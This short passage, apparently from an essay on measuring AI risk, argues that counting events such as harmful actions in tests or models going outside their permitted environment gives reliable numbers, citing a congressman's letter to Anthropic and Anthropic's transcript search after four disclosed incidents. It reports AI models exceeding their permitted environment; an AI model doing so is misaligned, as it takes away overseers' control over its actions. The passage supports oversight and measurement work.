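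Numbers are more reliable when they come from counting events. Developers can measure how often a model takes harmful actions in a fixed test, even if the link between that rate and catastrophe is uncertain. They can also count how many times a model goes outside its permitted environment. US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had done that in the past year, and complained in a letter of 2 September that the company had not answered (Casar, 2026). Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts found no more incidents as severe as the four it had disclosed, but a count of the milder ones would be the closest AI equivalent to NASA's record of burned O-rings.
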